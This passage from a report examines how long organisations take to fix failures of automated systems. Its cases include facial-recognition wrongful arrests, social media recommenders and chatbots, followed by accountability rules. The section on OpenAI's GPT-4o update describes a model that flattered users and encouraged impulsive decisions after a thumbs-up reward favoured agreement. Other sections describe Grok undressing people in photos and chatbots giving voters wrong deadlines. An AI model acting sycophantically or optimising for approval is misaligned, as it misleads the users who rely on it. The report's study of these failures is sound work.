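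The police department changed its rules after Woodruff sued in August 2023. Within about a week of her suit, the police chief acknowledged that including the person who looks most like the suspect could taint a lineup. Williams had sued in April 2021 without a comparable result. He settled in 2024 for $300,000, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*, and for rules that a federal court can enforce until June 2028.

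The rules are in an agreement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), in which the city admits no liability. Police may not seek an arrest on a match and a lineup identification without other reliable evidence. They may not hold a lineup unless they have an independent reason to suspect the person. Any warrant request must include a report with the probe image, a list of its defects and a warning that the match is not an identification. The department must also audit its cases from February 2017 to August 2023 and tell prosecutors about any arrest based on a match, with or without a lineup, that lacked independent evidence. The audit covers old leads that the 2019 policy did not address.

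The rule that two examiners and a supervisor must approve each match adds little, because three people in the same unit had approved Woodruff's. The requirement for independent evidence matters more. A lineup is a weak second check because the software has already chosen someone who resembles the culprit. Philip Mayor, an ACLU lawyer quoted in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), calls this using a computer "to create a rigged lineup".

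Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50 of 100 matches are right and that witnesses pick the true culprit from a lineup 60% of the time. If they picked an innocent person who didn't resemble the culprit 5% of the time, the lineups would confirm 30 right matches and two or three wrong ones, so about 92% of the confirmed suspects would be the right person. If they picked an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, the lineups would confirm 20 wrong matches, and the share would fall to 60%. Having more people sign off on the original match would change these figures only if they caught some of the errors.

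### Fargo and the wrong photograph

In spring 2025, a woman used a fake army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had a similar case, ran the photograph on a fake identity card through software that The Jerusalem Post names as Clearview AI. The software matched the photograph to a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota.

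According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance photographs. This mattered because the photograph on a fake card may not show the person using it. Even a perfect match to the card might have identified only the woman whose photograph the fraudsters had used.

A prosecutor's office reviewed the case, a judge issued a warrant, and US Marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025. She spent 163 days in custody, usually rounded up to six months. Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026) gives the Fargo police timeline, which can be used to break down those 163 days.

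| Period in 2025 | Days | What had to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July to 30 October | 108 | Tennessee had to hand her over |
| 30 October to 5 December | 36 | Fargo police had to learn that she was in the local jail |
| 5 to 12 December | 7 | Her lawyer had to tell police of her alibi |
| 12 to 24 December | 12 | Police had to interview her, and the charges had to end |

Not all of the 108 days resulted from the false match. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports, citing Lipps's own complaint, that Tennessee was also dealing with alleged probation violations in unrelated matters. The next 36 days seem to have resulted from a communication gap between organisations. Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, explained in WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*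 that the jail notifies prosecutors, not the investigating police, when someone arrives. He later said his department could have resolved the matter sooner if it had been notified.

There is evidence against that account. In *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error*, Kramer reports on an email showing that six Fargo detectives were told of the arrest in July. If so, the police knew about it for almost five months and nobody acted on the information. Each detective may have expected another to act, but they may equally have seen the email only as good news about a wanted suspect. They could not have learned from a notice of arrest that she was innocent. The error was discovered when a defence lawyer, who had every reason to look, produced bank records placing her in Tennessee. She was freed 12 days later.

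Clearing Lipps's name has been slower. The charges were dismissed "without prejudice", so prosecutors could bring them again. Three months later, Zibolski still declined to apologise to her because the investigation was open.

There was little progress toward changing the practice until journalists began asking questions in March 2026. In mid-March Zibolski said he did not believe his department had made mistakes. On 19 March, 248 days after the arrest, he learned which photograph West Fargo had used for its search, and on 24 March he publicly acknowledged errors. The Fargo Police Department's first policy on the subject, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), is dated 25 March.

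The policy makes the head of criminal investigations responsible for auditing every search. A supervisor must approve each request and check for independent evidence before a case goes to prosecutors. Detectives should submit all the pictures from an incident, and may no longer use other police departments' systems. None of these rules addresses the 36 days in jail. According to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026), the police were separately working with the sheriff's office on a way to notify each other.

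Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September (Ratanpal, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, 2026). She alleges that the detective knew she lived in Tennessee and did not look like the woman on the surveillance video. She also alleges that he did not disclose that the match came from a fake card (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, 2026). The city denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case (Electric 94.9, *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*, 2026).

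| Person | Time in custody | Arrest to end of charges | Arrest to change of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | 30 hours | 2 weeks | 3 years 7 months, or 4 years 5 months to the settlement |
| Porcha Woodruff | Less than a day | 19 days | About 6 months |
| Angela Lipps | 163 days | 162 days | 254 days |

Williams was released soonest of the people whose cases led to no change for years, while Lipps, who spent the longest in jail, saw the practice change within nine months. The speed of release is therefore a poor guide to the speed of correction. In both cities the rules changed within weeks of new publicity. Publicity was not always enough, though, since Woodruff was arrested even after Williams's case drew national attention in 2020.

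### Was the rule clear and simply ignored?

Police departments and vendors have long said that a match is only a lead. If everyone knew that, the officers who made these arrests would have broken a clear rule, and unclear responsibility would do little to explain the arrests.

Two cases fit that explanation well, if the allegations are true. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He alleges in his complaint that the department's own policy forbade treating a match as an identification. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 a federal judge allowed his suit against the individual detective to go ahead. The judge saw good reason to think that the warrant would not have been issued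 if the detective had fully explained how he arrived at Osorio's name. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not decide whether the allegations are true.

The second is Robert Dillon's. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child from a restaurant, and software allegedly rated Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, a 93% match. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks of his 2024 arrest. In ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026), Dillon says that clearing his record then took nearly a year, with the ACLU's help. He is suing several agencies, including the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which oversees the system across Florida. The office says that its training is unequivocal, that results are never "matches", and that liability "rests solely with any officer" who made an arrest based on a result alone. The Jacksonville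 Beach police said they could not comment.

The rule tells officers what a match does not prove, but the Florida reply shows that it can also leave a gap in responsibility. The database holder can say the officer was responsible, while the officer's employer may never have provided its own training. West Fargo's police took a similar position, saying they had shared Lipps's name at Fargo's request and had not had enough evidence to charge anyone themselves. In KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*, a man named Nielsen, apparently speaking for West Fargo's police, said "it's their job" to decide whether to bring charges, referring to the agencies that receive such leads. That division of labour is correct, but Fargo did not know which photograph West Fargo had used for the search.

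A mistaken match can also come from outside the police. In a lawsuit in Reno, Nevada, Jason Killinger alleges that a casino's face recognition system mistook him for a man the casino had banned, and that an officer arrested him although he had identification. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, writes that the case raises questions about how police train officers to handle such matches and how much they rely on private security systems. A department's policy on its own searches may not cover a match that an officer receives from a security guard.

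Woodruff's case fits the explanation worst. The detective had a lineup identification as well as the match, and the court did not find that this fell short of probable cause. Officials followed the rule on paper and still arrested the wrong woman. Fargo's first policy appeared eight months after the arrest there, so there may have been no local rule to ignore.

Even where an officer did break a clear rule, the violation explains the arrest but not the delay in undoing it. Woodruff's detective and Dillon's prosecutors both accepted early on that they had the wrong person. Woodruff's case then took another 19 days to resolve and Dillon's most of a year, while clearing them depended on an office that had no pressing reason to act. Holding detectives personally liable might prevent some arrests but would do little to shorten these delays.

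### What vendors did after an audit

Vendors control the software, which can make errors more likely for some people than for others. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, audited software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The products were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and about 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women.

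A year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published a follow-up audit of the three companies and two that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. Comparing the two groups comes close to an experiment on the effect of public naming.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
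| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Each of the five companies was clearly responsible for its own product throughout, so clearer ownership cannot explain why the named ones did better. A more likely reason is that their error rates were published next to those of competitors.

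The comparison has weaknesses. Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so those companies may also have been improving from a worse start. Buolamwini and Gebru did not choose the named companies at random, and a company that knew the test could have tuned its software to it. Amazon correctly objected that guessing gender is a different task from recognising a face. A more accurate algorithm would not have helped Lipps, because the detectives misunderstood which picture the software had searched for.

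### What British police leaders knew

British police forces search custody photographs through a shared national database, so changing one setting can affect every force. The Home Office, the interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the search software and published the results in December 2025. At a lower match threshold, searches for white people who were not in the database wrongly returned a candidate 0.04% of the time. The rate was 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women.

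The Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported that month that police leaders had known about the bias since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council had responded by raising the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change a month later. The ICO, which regulates data protection, said in December 2025 that nobody had told it about the problem before, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

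The Home Office replied that trained staff check every possible match, and that it had bought a replacement algorithm without significant bias, which would be tested in early 2026. Detroit's intelligence unit also relied on staff checks, and they failed three times.

The council had the authority to reduce the bias and did so by changing a single setting, so lack of an owner does not explain this delay. It reversed the change because police forces noticed the loss of leads at once, while the people harmed by false matches did not know that the software had picked them out. The published percentages do not show how many of the lost leads would have pointed to the right person, which anyone choosing the threshold would need to know.

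## Recommenders and chatbots built and run by one company

A face recognition match can pass through half a dozen organisations before it leads to an arrest, but a social network usually builds, runs and repairs its own recommender, the software that chooses which posts and accounts each user sees. The big chatbot companies have similar control over their own apps. These companies have fixed some failures within days but taken years to fix others, which suggests that confusion between organisations is not the main cause of slow repair.

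### Facebook's ranking fault

Facebook limits the reach of some posts without deleting them, a practice it calls demotion. In October 2021 its engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed, the main list of posts each user sees. The feed was promoting posts it should have demoted, according to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), which drew on a leaked internal report. Accounts that had repeatedly spread misinformation got up to 30% more views worldwide. The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

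The engineers could not find the cause, and they watched the surge fade after a few weeks and then return several times before they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. They had first noticed the surge in October 2021, 131 to 161 days earlier. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, confirmed that it had detected the problem on five occasions and traced it to a software bug. It called the effects small and temporary.

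Low priority probably doesn't explain the five months, because Facebook treated the fault as a level-one incident, one step below a global outage. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, blamed the company's size. Size can blur ownership, but The Verge didn't report which team owned the ranking code or whether teams passed the problem to one another. The documented obstacle is technical. The bug had been in the software since 2019 without a noticeable effect, so the engineers had no recent release to suspect. They also had less to examine each time the surge faded.

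Outsiders could not have reported this fault, because someone who sees a misleading post can't tell that Facebook meant to show it to fewer people. The public learned of the problem from a leak, 20 days after the fix.

### The 2018 change to Facebook's feed

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would favour posts likely to start conversations between friends and family. It called these conversations "meaningful social interactions" and estimated them from comments, reshares and reactions. Facebook's researchers warned that the change rewarded outrage, according to internal documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in September 2021. Staff proposed removing the boost for posts that the software predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. In April 2020, an employee wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, would not adopt the proposal broadly if it materially reduced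 meaningful social interactions.

The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that, starting in 2017, Facebook's ranking formula counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation. Facebook reduced the weight of emoji reactions in steps and set it to zero for the angry face in September 2020, at least eight months after that finding. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

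Changing the weight meant changing a number, so diagnosis and engineering can explain little of those eight months. The documents describe employees proposing changes and executives worrying about engagement. At least for the angry face, the feared loss of engagement did not occur. Facebook told the Journal that any ranking algorithm risks promoting some harmful posts, and that it had staff working to limit this.

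### Teen safety at Instagram

Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025) describes an internal report that Meta executives shared in June 2019. The report covered adults whom Instagram had identified as behaving in a predatory way towards children. Over three months, Instagram had recommended 2 million minors' accounts to these adults. Minors made up 27% of the accounts it suggested they follow, compared with 7% of its suggestions to adults in general.

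One remedy, which Meta considered in 2019, was to make teenagers' accounts private by default, so that strangers would need permission to follow them. A court filing alleges that Meta decided against the plan after finding that it would "likely smash engagement", according to a summary by Senator Schatz's office of a letter from senators. According to AllMind's summary of a brief by people suing Meta, the company reportedly estimated that a private default could reduce Instagram's monthly active teenagers by about 1.5 million and prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day.

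Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) says that in 2021 the company announced private defaults for under-16s in the US who opened new Instagram accounts, and encouraged those with existing accounts to switch. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2025) says that Meta began making accounts private by default only in 2024, which leaves out the 2021 change. But under that change, existing public accounts stayed public unless their users acted on a notification.

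| Step | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | June 2019 | Executives share the report on predatory adults |
| Proposal and decision | 2019 | Meta considers private accounts for all teenagers and reportedly rejects them |
| Partial change | 2021 | Private default for new accounts of under-16s in the US |
| Second warning | 2022 | An audit allegedly finds that Instagram recommended 1.4 million potentially inappropriate adults to teenagers in one day |
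| Wider change | September 2024 | Instagram starts moving teenagers into private accounts automatically |
| Binding rule | August 2026 | Meta agrees to keep the private default, in a settlement that needs court approval |

The automatic switch came five years and three months after the first warning. The court filings describe a proposal, an estimate of its cost and a refusal. If the problem had got lost between teams, the filings would probably show forwarded reports and no decision. In testimony to the US Senate, Norring (2026) quotes a Meta employee who wrote that "child safety is an explicit non-goal this half", which suggests that someone had set the priorities.

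Facebook had a similar problem with "People You May Know", which suggests new contacts. In 2021, one employee attributed 75% of inappropriate contact between adults and minors to this feature. Executives rejected a redesign that would have stopped it recommending adults to minors, according to beSpacific's *Facebook and Instagram’s algorithms facilitated child sexual harassment*. It was again clear who was responsible for the decision, but those executives were unwilling to make the fix, and the employees who wanted it couldn't authorise it.

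Testimony from 2026 complicates that reading. Four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told the jury that Meta had consistently put profit before safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*). A week later, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that it was "news to me" that employees had limited how much teen safety data he saw (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*). If employees did this without his knowledge, he lacked information he needed, and Instagram had a form of diffuse responsibility even though one person was in charge. However, an executive in his position would also benefit from not having known. The senators asked Meta which teams had taken part in the 2019 decision, so even they could not tell who had made it.

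The selection of evidence is also biased. Lawyers suing Meta want to prove that it knew about the harm and chose growth, so they have much more reason to quote refusals than muddled emails about whose job something was. KOAA reports that a Meta spokesperson told Scripps News that the allegations "rely on cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". The company says the full record shows more than a decade of real changes to protect teenagers. But it doesn't dispute that the job is its own. Its lawyer told the Oakland jury that Meta believes it has a responsibility to act on its own on these issues.

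Meta and the states announced a settlement eight days into the Oakland trial, so no jury decided the case. Meta would pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). It would also have to respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, and an independent auditor would check its compliance. Meta could meet the deadline by rejecting a report, so a response would not necessarily fix the problem.

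Meta (2026) argues that the new protections will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too, because teenagers who face limits on one app move to another. This is fair for time limits, but Meta alone decides which accounts Instagram recommends to adults.

The private default does not seem to have ended the problem. For Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), researchers set up accounts posing as teenagers and as adults trying to reach them. Instagram still recommended adult strangers to the fake teenagers' accounts in many cases, according to Value the Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*. "Many cases" can't be compared with the 2019 percentages, so the recommendations may have become much rarer.

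### Testing TikTok twice

Outsiders can get some idea of whether a recommender has improved by repeating a test, which is roughly what Amnesty International did with TikTok's feed. In 2023, it published tests using accounts that gave their age as 13 and showed an interest in sad videos. Within 3 to 20 minutes, more than half of the videos were about mental health struggles. In October 2025, it published a similar test with three accounts in France. Within 15 to 20 minutes, the feeds consisted almost entirely of videos about mental health, and up to half of the videos were sad or depressive. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes.

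The tests suggest that the pattern persisted for two years after Amnesty first reported it, but they used few accounts and took place in different countries, so they can't show whether the feed got better or worse. After the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran an earlier test in 2022, TikTok said the researchers' activity did not reflect how real people use the app. But a teenager who is already unhappy may well linger on sad videos, much as the testers did.

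Global Witness, another campaign group, tested TikTok before and after a reported fix. In early 2025, it found that TikTok's search suggestions were leading accounts with a stated age of 13 to pornography. It told TikTok, which said it had acted. When Global Witness repeated the test in July and August, it found such suggestions again. TikTok may have removed the reported examples without changing whatever produced them.

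### An update that OpenAI withdrew within days

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see the problem by Sunday, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore started limiting the harm about two days after the update had reached all users, and finished the rollback about two days later.

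OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, so the new score probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main score that limited sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

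Before the launch, expert testers had told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI chose to launch it, and later called this the wrong decision.

Some OpenAI staff were already researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not part of the pre-release checks, none of which measured sycophancy. So besides making a bad decision, OpenAI had no one clearly responsible for catching the problem before the launch. Afterwards, it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

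The rollback removed the update but not every cause of sycophancy. OpenAI says it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" before April. The parents of a 16-year-old who died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. The slower part of the correction was refining the training methods to steer the model away from sycophancy, which OpenAI promised to do in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* without giving a date for finishing.

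### Grok's edited photographs

In late December 2025, the social network X made it easy for users to edit other people's photographs with Grok, its sister company's chatbot. Many used it to undress real women and, in some cases, children. The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, says it contacted X urgently on 5 January 2026. On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, nine days after Ofcom's message, X announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Reuters reported in February that Grok still sometimes made sexualised pictures of people who had not consented.

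The harm was visible on X and came from a new feature that its operator could have switched off, so nobody had to search for the cause. Yet the first restriction left the feature available to paying users. X and xAI, the company behind Grok, belonged to the same group, so difficulty in finding the responsible company probably doesn't explain much of the delay.

### Wrong answers about voting

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots and AI search tools common questions from voters. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one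 time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

A separate test had similar results. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong election date in two answers.

Anthropic and Microsoft replied differently to the nonprofit's findings, NPR reported in November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

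Even if Anthropic's explanation is correct, a voter who asks about a deadline may not have the safeguards either when using a product that another company built on Claude through the developer interface. Anthropic might expect the other company to add them, while that company might assume that Claude already has them. In Anthropic's own tests, two of its 2026 models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. Searching makes a current answer more likely, but a model can still find an old page or misread a new one.

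Outsiders can check little of Microsoft's reply without a date and a second test. AlgorithmWatch ran such a test in 2024. It told Microsoft, Google and OpenAI about errors their chatbots had made on two German state elections held on 1 September, then asked the chatbots similar questions about a third election on 22 September. Only Microsoft's answers had changed. All three companies had about three weeks and sole control of their products, so ownership can't explain why only Microsoft responded.

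Elections also set a deadline for correcting errors. The American nonprofit published its results on 26 October, eight days before the vote. A correction in December would not help anyone who had missed an October registration deadline.

### Reversible and built-in faults

The time between a warning and a remedy varied enormously among these companies, although each controlled the product that needed changing.

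| Failure | Warning to remedy | Was there a recent change to undo? | What the remedy put at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | About 2 days from full release to mitigation, 4 to rollback | Yes | Some popularity in early tests |
| Grok's edited photographs | 9 days from Ofcom's message to the block | Yes | A new feature |
| Facebook's ranking fault | 131 to 161 days | No, the bug dated from 2019 | Nothing obvious |
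| Weight of angry reactions | At least 8 months | No, the setting dated from 2017 | Engagement, though none was lost |
| Instagram's public teen accounts | 5 years 3 months | No | An estimated 1.5 million monthly active teenagers |

Errors caused by a recent change are easier to fix because engineers can undo the change without understanding what went wrong. OpenAI finished its rollback while it was still investigating the cause, and Microsoft's engineers often end cloud incidents the same way. Facebook's engineers, however, had no version from the previous week to return to, and Instagram's public accounts were part of its design. Removing a built-in fault means choosing a new design, which gives everyone who benefits from the old one a chance to object.

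Companies also correct errors faster when users can see the harm. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery and post examples of it, whereas a girl would not know that Instagram had recommended her account to a predatory stranger. It is harder to judge whether having a team that could act alone also sped up the correction, because OpenAI didn't explain in its account who ordered the rollback or whether anyone else had to agree.

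These conditions make a quick fix possible, but a company can still choose to wait. Anthropic met all of them when it changed the Claude Code default, but it at first still preferred the new setting and waited 34 days before reversing the change.

The contrast between fast and slow cases is probably exaggerated, since companies like to publish timelines of quick repairs, while slow ones tend to become public through leaks and lawsuits. Comparing two failures at the same company reduces this bias. Meta took about five months to fix a ranking bug that its engineers couldn't find. It took more than five years, roughly 12 to 15 times as long, to make teenagers' accounts private automatically, even though it had already considered that remedy in 2019.

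## Which assignments of responsibility shorten the path to a fix

Meta took more than five years to change Instagram's settings, even though it didn't need anyone else's help. Giving control to one capable party is therefore not enough. Companies, contracts and laws have assigned responsibility in several other ways, but each can help only if it addresses the step where a problem report is stuck.

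| Assignment | Step it can shorten | Best measured effect | Strength of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call team with power to act | Triage and mitigation | Time to mitigate fell 38% in one Azure team after automatic routing began | Weak: before and after, one team, and a test of routing rather than of power |
| One legally responsible maker | Triage, and delivery once the maker admits a defect | None; Tesla's update was due a week after a recall decision that took 844 days | Case histories only |
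| Outside deadline with publicity | The decision to correct | Publication multiplied the chance of a patch by about 2.5 | Moderate: many flaws, but nobody chose them at random |
| Named executive | The decision to act | Bank staff who said leaders take responsibility rose from 58% to 66% | Weak: an opinion survey with no comparison group |
| Duty to report | The first report | Danish air traffic controllers' reports rose from about 15 a year to over 900 | Moderate for reporting, silent on repair |
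| Coordinator who can assign a report | Triage between companies | 16.8% of popular websites fixed a flaw after coordinators heard of it, against 2.2% with no report | Strong: random assignment, but few fixes, and the coordinators could only forward reports |

Only the figure for coordinators comes from a randomised experiment, and that experiment doesn't test the power that would make a coordinator useful. The figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the six assignments.

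An on-call team is best at mitigation. It fails when the faulty part belongs to another company, or when switching something off is a business decision that the engineers on duty aren't authorized to make. A legally responsible maker can't pass a complaint on to its supplier, but it can still deny that there is a defect. An outside deadline puts pressure on a maker that is reluctant to admit one. The deadline does little for a failure with no known remedy, and a company can meet it with a patch that blocks only the reported example.

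The national response teams showed that a coordinator fails when it can only pass on an email. Some power over the recipient seems to help. The internet provider got more vulnerable devices fixed when it cut off the customers who had them than when it only emailed them. None of the experiments tested a coordinator that could tell one company to act before the others.

### Named executives

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It wrote that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned". The commission's work led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. One of these managers, the head of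 operations, is responsible for a bank's internal technology. Regulators can penalise managers who fail to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business.

A named executive could speed up fixes that are waiting for a decision, like the private default at Instagram. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, surveyed 140 firms for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). About 95% of the 120 firms that replied said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. Around 70% of the PRA's own supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

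The survey's main weakness is that firms were answering their own regulator, and the PRA itself urges caution for that reason. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covers less than a tenth of regulated firms, but 120 replies are enough to distinguish 95% from 50%. A more independent figure comes from the Banking Standards Board, which asked bank employees whether senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. Agreement rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019, but that survey had no comparison group and its membership changed.

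There are roughly 7,850 senior manager posts, but in about four and a half years firms told the PRA of only 16 cases in which they had disciplined a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules. If behaviour did improve, fear of penalties is unlikely to be the whole reason. Australia adopted a similar regime, and Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh (*Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, 2023) surveyed and interviewed executives and their staff at 15 organisations there. They found that executives felt more accountable and worked more diligently.

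None of this measures how long a known fault stayed open, but the PRA could probably find out. After important meetings, its supervisors write to firms about the main risks, and these letters increasingly ask for a named senior manager to deal with each one. Comparing how long firms took to resolve issues with and without a named manager would be a far better test than another survey, provided that supervisors didn't ask for names mainly on the harder issues.

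The regime also has drawbacks. Half the firms reported that the industry had become more risk-averse, and a few found it hard to recruit a head of operations because the job covers so much. That breadth could also make this assignment of responsibility fail, because an executive who answers for every system in a bank may have little contact with the one that is wrongly rejecting loan applicants.

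The government and regulators are now scaling back the regime. Under the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2026), since 24 April a firm has been able to fill an unexpected vacancy with an unapproved stand-in for longer. The firm must apply for approval within 12 weeks, and the regulators then have three months to decide. The conduct rules for senior managers now also apply to the stand-in. A forthcoming second round of changes is meant to reduce the number of posts that need advance approval.

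How the regime applies to AI is less settled. MPs asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, to explain by the end of 2026 what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The lawyer David Rundle thinks the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026)). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November the FCA reminded firms that obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when it uses AI agents. The reminder makes clear who is accountable for a failure, but not what they must do or by when.

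### Model owners in American banks

US bank regulators went a level lower and called for an owner for each model. Their 2011 guidance, which the FDIC (2024) reproduces, made the "model owner" in a business unit accountable for the model's use and performance. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models naming the people responsible. Separate risk-control staff were to have the authority to restrict a model's use, and to report problems with a plan for correcting them.

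Separating a model's owner from the control staff is useful because a lending department that earns money from a scoring model has a reason to keep it running while it looks into a complaint. If control staff outside the department can restrict the model, the bank can mitigate the harm without waiting for the owner to agree. The guidance also called for banks to run their own checks on models bought from vendors and to plan for the vendor ending support. But it couldn't give banks access to the vendor's code, so a bank's model owner might still be unable to correct an error.

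On 17 April 2026, the regulators replaced this text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still recommends clear roles and "well-defined accountability", but its passage on roles no longer defines a model owner or says that control staff should be able to restrict a model. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

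The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), guidance from the regulator of national banks, excludes generative AI and AI agents. It therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not its generative AI chatbot, although the bank's general risk controls should apply to both. The guidance is mainly meant for banks with over $30 billion in assets. It also announces a forthcoming request for information on how banks use AI.

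Neither version of the guidance gives figures on when banks found and closed faults, or specifies a number of days for a correction. Banks have had named model owners for fifteen years, so they should have good records of those dates.

### A deadline to report is not a deadline to fix

Most new AI laws regulate the report and leave the timing of the repair open.

| Rule | Who it covers | What must happen, and when | Status |
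|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report a serious incident within 15 days, 10 after a death, or 2 if it is widespread or disrupts critical infrastructure | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
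| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| White House timetable | Six companies | Form a safety team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |

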